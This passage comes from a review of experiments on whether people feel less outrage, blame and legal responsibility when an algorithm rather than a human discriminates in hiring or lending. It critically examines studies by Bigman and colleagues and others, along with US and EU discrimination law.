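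The published evidence for less perceived prejudice is much stronger. Bigman and colleagues report the comparison in five of their main experiments, and participants saw the algorithm as less prejudiced each time, with *d* between 0.25 and 0.77. People who explained the discrimination in their own words showed the same pattern. Still, four studies in the opposite direction are too many to dismiss as a fluke, especially from a team that shared a member with the original one. They suggest that the perception depends on how researchers describe the case or ask about it. If people are sometimes more inclined to see sexism in an algorithm, the motive theory predicts more outrage in those cases too, but the abstract does not mention outrage.

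### What happens when people learn the source of the bias

If outrage depends on motive, people should be less outraged when they learn that a bias came from old data rather than from dislike. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment that found this. Matthias Forstmann and Isabel Sonder, psychologists at the University of Zurich, published it in *The Journal of Social Psychology*. Their 310 participants, mostly university students in Switzerland, each read two stories about a bank that screens loan applications using star ratings. An employee gave the ratings in one story and an AI system gave them in the other. Both gave fewer stars to applicants with foreign-sounding names, even when their finances were comparable.

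Half the participants also learned where the bias came from. The AI had trained on decades of lending data from a time when people with migration backgrounds earned less and lenders considered them less creditworthy. Decades of work at the bank during the same period had shaped the employee's judgment. As in the hiring experiments, people were less outraged at the AI than at the employee, and the historical explanation further reduced their outrage at the AI. This is consistent with Study 5, in which technology workers who said they knew more about AI were less outraged at the program.

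A hiring experiment produced a different result. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, asked 716 Americans about an algorithm that gave Black applicants lower scores than similarly qualified White applicants. One group read only that. A second group also read that the algorithm had learned from past human decisions, and a third read in addition that it would reproduce any bias in those decisions.

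Neither explanation significantly changed how fair people considered the algorithm or how much they trusted it. On a scale from −3 to 3, for example, each explanation lowered ratings of how fair the scores were by about 0.16 points, with a standard error of about 0.2. Participants had apparently understood the explanations, because those who received one were more likely than the others to believe that algorithms perpetuate bias. Lima and colleagues point out that ratings were already low, averaging between −1.3 and −1.4, which left limited room for them to fall. The low ratings do less to explain why judgments did not soften, since ratings had plenty of room to rise.

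Reactions also differed between racial groups, which the overall average does not show. White participants reacted more negatively than others to the warning that the algorithm could perpetuate bias. The difference was clearer when Lima and colleagues gave half the sample a short account of racial discrimination in American hiring. White participants then rated the algorithm's scores about 0.27 points less fair, while participants from other racial groups rated them 0.39 points fairer. One possible reason for the higher ratings is that a reminder of discrimination by human employers makes an algorithm look better by comparison. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, similarly suggest that women who often face bias from people may turn to algorithms in the hope of a neutral evaluation.

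The split by race should be interpreted with some caution. About a third of the participants whom Lima and colleagues grouped as disadvantaged were Black, and a similar share were Asian, although the story concerned only Black and White applicants. A follow-up, *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), found that information about systemic injustice had no significant effect on how people saw any type of algorithm.

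### How people react when their own group loses out

In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) studied only people from the group that the algorithm disadvantaged. They propose that these people react badly when an algorithm seems to sort people as humans do, by putting them into social categories and applying stereotypes.

In one experiment, 191 women read that a company's recruiting algorithm was biased either against women or in their favour. Their attitude to the company averaged 2.53 out of 7 in the first case and 3.55 in the second. Those who read about bias against women also agreed more strongly that the algorithm had relied on stereotypes, such as that women are emotional or give up easily. This belief statistically accounted for about a fifth of the difference in attitude, so most of the reaction came from something else, perhaps the harm itself.

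Three further experiments varied the cause of the bias. The figures below are average ratings on seven-point scales from people who read about discrimination against their own group. Higher ratings are more favourable.

| Participants | Cause of the bias | Response when the story gave this cause | Response when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 366 African Americans | Unrepresentative training data in a hospital's face recognition | 3.24 | 4.04 |
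| 380 African Americans | A proxy in car insurance pricing | 1.81 | 2.34 |
| 422 women | A statistical rule in a university's course offers | 4.66 | 4.11 |

People responded worse to a company or hospital when the bias came from unrepresentative data or from a proxy, a characteristic that stands in for another, as a postcode can for race. They responded less badly to a university when the bias came from a statistical rule, which uses historical facts about a group, such as that women take more leave to care for relatives. In separate tests, Sarial-Abi and Giannetti found that people saw human-like sorting when the cause was unrepresentative data or a proxy, but not when it was a statistical rule.

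This need not contradict the Swiss experiment, in which an explanation based on data reduced outrage, or Study 7, in which a more humanlike algorithm provoked no more outrage, because the studies asked different people about different things. Forstmann and Sonder's participants were mostly students judging as outsiders, and they rated their anger at an AI and at a person who had done the same thing. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti's participants belonged to the disadvantaged group and judged the organisation. They never read about a human discriminator, so they might have been even angrier at one. Their reactions are therefore compatible with an outrage deficit, and with Bonezzi and Ostinelli's finding that stigmatised groups also see less bias in algorithms than in humans.

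Lima and colleagues may have found no effect because of the outcome they measured. A person can become less angry on learning that nobody meant any harm and still consider the result just as unfair. This can't be the full answer, because Bigman and colleagues included ratings of injustice in several of their outrage measures and still found less outrage at algorithms than at humans. Lima and colleagues also told every participant about an algorithm, so their experiment could not show whether an explanation widens or narrows that gap.

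The content of the explanations probably matters as well. The Swiss story traced the bias to a period when migrants really did earn less, which makes the AI's ratings sound like an outdated inference from real facts. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti's statistical rule is similar, and it also softened reactions. Unrepresentative training data suggests that someone failed to include Black people, which gives readers a person to blame. Lima and colleagues told participants that the algorithm had learned from human decisions, which points back to human prejudice and offers much less of an excuse. An explanation may therefore reduce anger when it makes the bias look like an innocent reflection of the facts. This is a guess made after seeing the results, and testing it would require giving all these explanations to similar participants.

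## From outrage to accountability

In most of these experiments, people rated their outrage at what the screener had done. Nobody can sue or boycott SigmaEvalu8, so any pressure for change has to fall on the company that uses it. People could be less angry about an algorithm's ratings and still be just as angry with the employer.

### Outrage at the company

For Study 3, Bigman and colleagues recruited 482 Americans and analysed the answers of 458. They suspected that some people would object to hiring by algorithm before anything had gone wrong, so they measured outrage at AeonTech's hiring practices twice. Participants first answered knowing only that SigmaEvalu8 or a human resources specialist screened the résumés. They answered the same questions again after learning that the screener had given women lower ratings.

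| Outrage at AeonTech (0–100) | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the discrimination | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| After | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| Rise | 40.9 | 48.7 |

Before learning of the discrimination, participants were twice as outraged at a company that screened résumés with an algorithm as at one that used a person. They also rated screening by algorithm as less acceptable (57.4 against 73.4). News of the discrimination then raised outrage by about 8 points less when the screener was an algorithm (*p* = .013), and lower perceived prejudice statistically accounted for about 5 of those points.

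The final levels of outrage did not differ significantly (*p* = .144), though outrage was slightly higher toward the company with the algorithm. The published figures imply that the true difference was probably between 1.5 points less outrage toward that company and 10 points more, so using an algorithm reduced outrage toward AeonTech trivially at most.

This fits poorly with the claim in the paper's abstract that people "are less likely to hold the organization responsible" for discrimination by an algorithm. Study 3 measured anger rather than responsibility, and participants ended up no less angry.

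The smaller rise is also hard to interpret. Bigman and colleagues point out that people may have understood the questions differently each time, thinking first about the use of an algorithm and later about sexism. Someone who swapped one complaint for the other would show a smaller rise even if the discrimination itself angered them just as much. They also suggest that the first rating may have anchored the second and hidden a real deficit. Asking a separate group only at the end would have helped settle this.

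### Blame and praise

In Study 4, participants compared AeonTech, where an algorithm rated applicants, with CompSolutions, where a human did. Some participants read that both companies were in the bottom 5% of technology firms for gender equality because their screeners rated women lower than men. Others read that both were in the top 5% because their screeners rated women higher. The researchers analysed responses from 211 people, who rated how much each company deserved blame and punishment, or praise and reward, and how angry or happy they were with its hiring.

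When the companies discriminated against women, negative ratings averaged 54.4 for the company that used the algorithm and 59.7 for the company that used the human (*p* = .014). This is better evidence for the abstract's claim, because the questions covered blame. But the gap is less than half the 12.3-point gap in outrage at the two screeners in Study 2. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that judging the companies together may also have drawn attention to a difference that people would otherwise have ignored.

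The company with the algorithm also got less credit for hiring many women, with positive ratings of 41.9 against 50.8. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm's lack of motives, which leaves people nothing to admire or resent. However, participants also rated this company more negatively for hiring many women (28.2 against 20.2), which the researchers had not predicted. A lack of motives should make both praise and criticism milder, so the extra criticism looks more like the general dislike of hiring by algorithm that appeared in Study 3. That dislike could also have reduced the praise.

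The story about equality has another problem. Both screeners favoured women over men, and some readers would call that discrimination too. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* found that liberals viewed hiring algorithms that prioritise historically marginalised groups as positively as neutral ones, while conservatives considered them as unfair as algorithms that favour privileged groups.

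### Legal liability

Study 8 produced a much larger gap. Bigman and colleagues recruited 240 men in the US and Canada and analysed the answers of 225. They chose men because they wanted the reactions of people outside the group discriminated against. The men read the AeonTech story and rated the screener's prejudice. They then read that women rejected by the company were suing it under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work. Agreement that the company was liable averaged 49.1 when an algorithm had rated the women and 66.6 when a human had (*d* = 0.61). Perceived prejudice statistically accounted for about 13 points of this 17.5-point difference.

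The study's wording probably explains much of this. The researchers told participants that the lawsuit "requires showing intentional prejudice", and one of the three statements to rate was that the company "acted out of intentional prejudice". A participant who had just described the algorithm as fairly unprejudiced would have been inconsistent to agree with that statement. The abstract reports that people are less likely to find the company legally liable, but Study 8 asked only about intentional discrimination.

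US law offers two routes to a discrimination claim. Disparate treatment requires showing that the employer intentionally treated people worse because of their sex, race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact concerns effects, whatever the employer's motives. If a practice such as a test or a screening program puts one group at a substantial disadvantage, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The audit at AeonTech would be a promising start to a disparate-impact case, but participants did not have that option.

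Even disparate treatment requires less than Study 8 implied. In 1991 the US Supreme Court ruled against the battery maker Johnson Controls, which had barred fertile women from jobs involving lead in order to protect unborn children. The Court held that a policy that openly treats women differently is intentional discrimination even if nobody bears women ill will. The ruling matches the distinction Bigman and colleagues draw between intention and motivation.

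Intent is hard to establish when software makes the decision, as *Mobley v. Workday* illustrates. Derek Mobley alleges that screening tools from Workday, a software company, led employers to reject him for more than a hundred jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claim continue. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim.

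Ordinary people's views of motive matter most in discrimination claims that require proof of intent. Under Title VII, plaintiffs who allege intentional discrimination can ask for a jury, but a judge decides claims that rest only on disparate impact.

The federal government has meanwhile retreated from enforcing disparate-impact law, the other route. President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close its pending ones. The order did not repeal the statute, so applicants can still sue, but they have to find the evidence and the money themselves.

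European Union law also prohibits indirect discrimination, which does not depend on motive. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify the rule as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes hiring systems as high-risk, requires their developers to examine training data for bias, and requires employers to assign people to oversee the systems. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

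### Who people hold responsible

Bigman and colleagues studied private companies. For public bodies, the best evidence is a preregistered survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, which Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) report in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*. They found that citizens do not hold a public organisation less responsible when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does. With a sample this large, the null result is unlikely to be due to too few participants.

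The Dutch may be unusually alert to this problem because their tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model that counted foreign nationality against applicants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. People may also expect more of a public body than of a technology company. Still, as in Study 3, people who learned that an algorithm had discriminated did not excuse the organisation.

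Alon-Barkat and colleagues did find that people held an organisation less responsible when an outside firm had developed the algorithm than when the organisation had developed it in-house. The researchers warn that this could weaken accountability when public bodies outsource their technology. The same could happen in hiring, since many employers buy their screening software. Amazon built its own tool, so the case behind most of the AeonTech stories may be one where people hold the employer most responsible.

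In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) separated the parties further in three studies with 1,153 participants. In the first, a technology firm called Systemy used an AI system to hire software developers, and the system rejected an applicant named Taylor. It either gave no reason, cited her lack of experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and Systemy each deserved.

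The sexist reason greatly increased blame for the developer and also increased blame for Systemy, but it did not significantly change blame for the AI. Two further studies, about a hospital system that gave patients low priority, produced much the same pattern. Discriminatory reasons mainly affected blame for the developer, whereas blame for the hospital depended more on whether the patient died. Lima and colleagues suggest that people assign blame according to what each party controls, since developers decide how a system works and users decide where to use it.

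Participants disagreed about whether it makes sense to blame a machine. Those who thought it did blamed the AI about as much as the people involved, while those who thought it didn't gave it almost no blame. Participants who emphasised the machine's role still blamed the developer, and slightly more than others did, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

This fits the earlier finding that readers were much angrier at CompNet when it came from a sexist company. People seem to focus on whoever made the software rather than on the software itself. But the studies had no version in which a human rejected Taylor, so they do not show whether people blame the developer, user and machine together as much as they would blame one prejudiced manager.

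### Paying to punish a machine

Xu and colleagues found that people had less desire to punish a discriminating algorithm than a discriminating human, but that this desire grew as the algorithm became more humanlike. Outrage showed no such increase in Bigman and colleagues' Study 7.

More recent experiments in Eng and Yam's *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (*Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*) suggest that people see machines as capable of wrongdoing and readily punish them for it. Dolan (2026) reports in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* that the experiments had more than 6,000 participants, who gave up their own money to retaliate against unfair machines as often as against unfair humans.

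This doesn't refute Xu and colleagues, because the wrongs were different. A person who receives an unfair share of money has a grievance whether or not the other party dislikes them. Discrimination may be unusual in that dislike is part of the offence. People may also behave differently when they are the victim and punishing costs them something than when they rate how much punishment a fictional screener deserves.

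In *Ultimatum bargaining*, Ozkes and Hanaki (2024) used a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Players generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. This makes sense if people punish partly to make someone feel it.

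Eng and Yam found that punishing a machine restores people's sense of justice less consistently than punishing a human does. Dolan reports that people felt more strongly that justice had been done when the machine sounded hurt or promised to make fairer offers, and suggests that organisations may need systems that can communicate accountability. The danger is that a hiring program could satisfy an applicant with a convincing apology while its ratings and the company's conduct stay the same.

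### Stereotypes

In their preprint, Bigman and colleagues also proposed that discrimination by an algorithm could make prejudice seem more reasonable. Participants read that either CompNet or an employee named Jonathan Miller had given immigrants from Central and South America lower credit limits than US citizens. In one example, an immigrant got half the limit of a citizen with the same age, job and salary. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "it can take time for immigrants to learn financial responsibility". Average agreement was 3.02 out of 5 when CompNet had discriminated and 2.84 when Miller had.

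The preprint's abstract describes this as greater endorsement of racial stereotypes, which overstates the result. The statements concerned cultures, nationalities and immigrants, and some were mild enough that a person could agree with them without hostility. The effect was small (*d* = 0.18) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = .054). The study does not appear in the published paper.

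Study 3 found no effect on beliefs about women and maths, but its sample was not quite large enough to rule out an effect as small as the preprint's. A belief about maths may also be harder to shift than one about credit. Bonezzi and Ostinelli's finding remains the better evidence that algorithms can lend support to stereotypes.

### Whether lower outrage is a mistake

Bigman and colleagues say they do not consider the outrage deficit irrational or a bias. They note that algorithms may be less likely than humans to discriminate unfairly. This is a good reason to expect less discrimination from algorithms in general, but a weak reason for leniency toward an algorithm that an audit has already found to discriminate.

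A better reason is that motive helps to predict what someone will do next. A manager who has contempt for women will probably mistreat his female colleagues too, and may resist attempts to correct him. A program that has learned skewed ratings has no contempt that could affect how it treats women elsewhere. Bigman and colleagues point out that its bias may also be easier to fix. If outrage is partly a judgment of character, it is reasonable to feel less of it towards software.

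Women who miss out on a job lose just as much whether a manager or a program discriminates against them, and one program can reject far more women than one manager. If biased software is easier to correct, the employer also has less excuse for failing to check it. So people could be less outraged at the algorithm and still be just as angry at the company, or even angrier. But most people consider carelessness less bad than malice, so some drop in total outrage seems defensible.

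People can still be accountable for discrimination by an algorithm even if nobody intended it. The Dutch experiment and the studies of blame suggest that most people accept this. The men in Study 8 came closer to rejecting it, but they were using a definition of liability that required prejudice.

### Less harm or less anger

Bigman and colleagues warn that lower outrage could weaken collective action and let discrimination go "unnoticed and unopposed". This is plausible, since outrage motivates people to act, but the experiments provide little direct support for it. The stories told participants about the discrimination, so the experiments could not test whether it would go unnoticed. Nor did opposition differ much, as the Norwegian technology workers supported an apology, an audit and hiring more women about as strongly whether the discrimination came from a program or a person.

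The paper's advice to companies is more questionable. Bigman and colleagues suggest that emphasising the role of algorithms in hiring might make the process seem fairer and reduce outrage if it turns out to discriminate. In their own Study 3, however, using an algorithm made people more outraged at AeonTech before they had heard of any discrimination, and no less outraged afterwards. The researchers also warn that "blaming the algorithm" could protect a company's reputation while making discrimination feel more permissible. Companies may be similarly tempted to blame old data, since that explanation reduced outrage at the AI in Forstmann and Sonder's experiment. The explanation may be true and still leave the ratings unchanged.

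Bigman and colleagues also suggest that companies can reduce public outrage by having diverse teams write their algorithms. They base this on Study 6, but the egalitarian company in that experiment differed from the sexist one in much more than the make-up of its team.

In Study 6, the program discriminated in the same way in every version of the story. A diverse team might well notice a problem that others would miss, but the study could not test this. It showed only that people are less angry about the same harm when they like the company that made the software. To find out whether a diverse team helps applicants, an employer would have to compare how different teams' software rates similar men and women.
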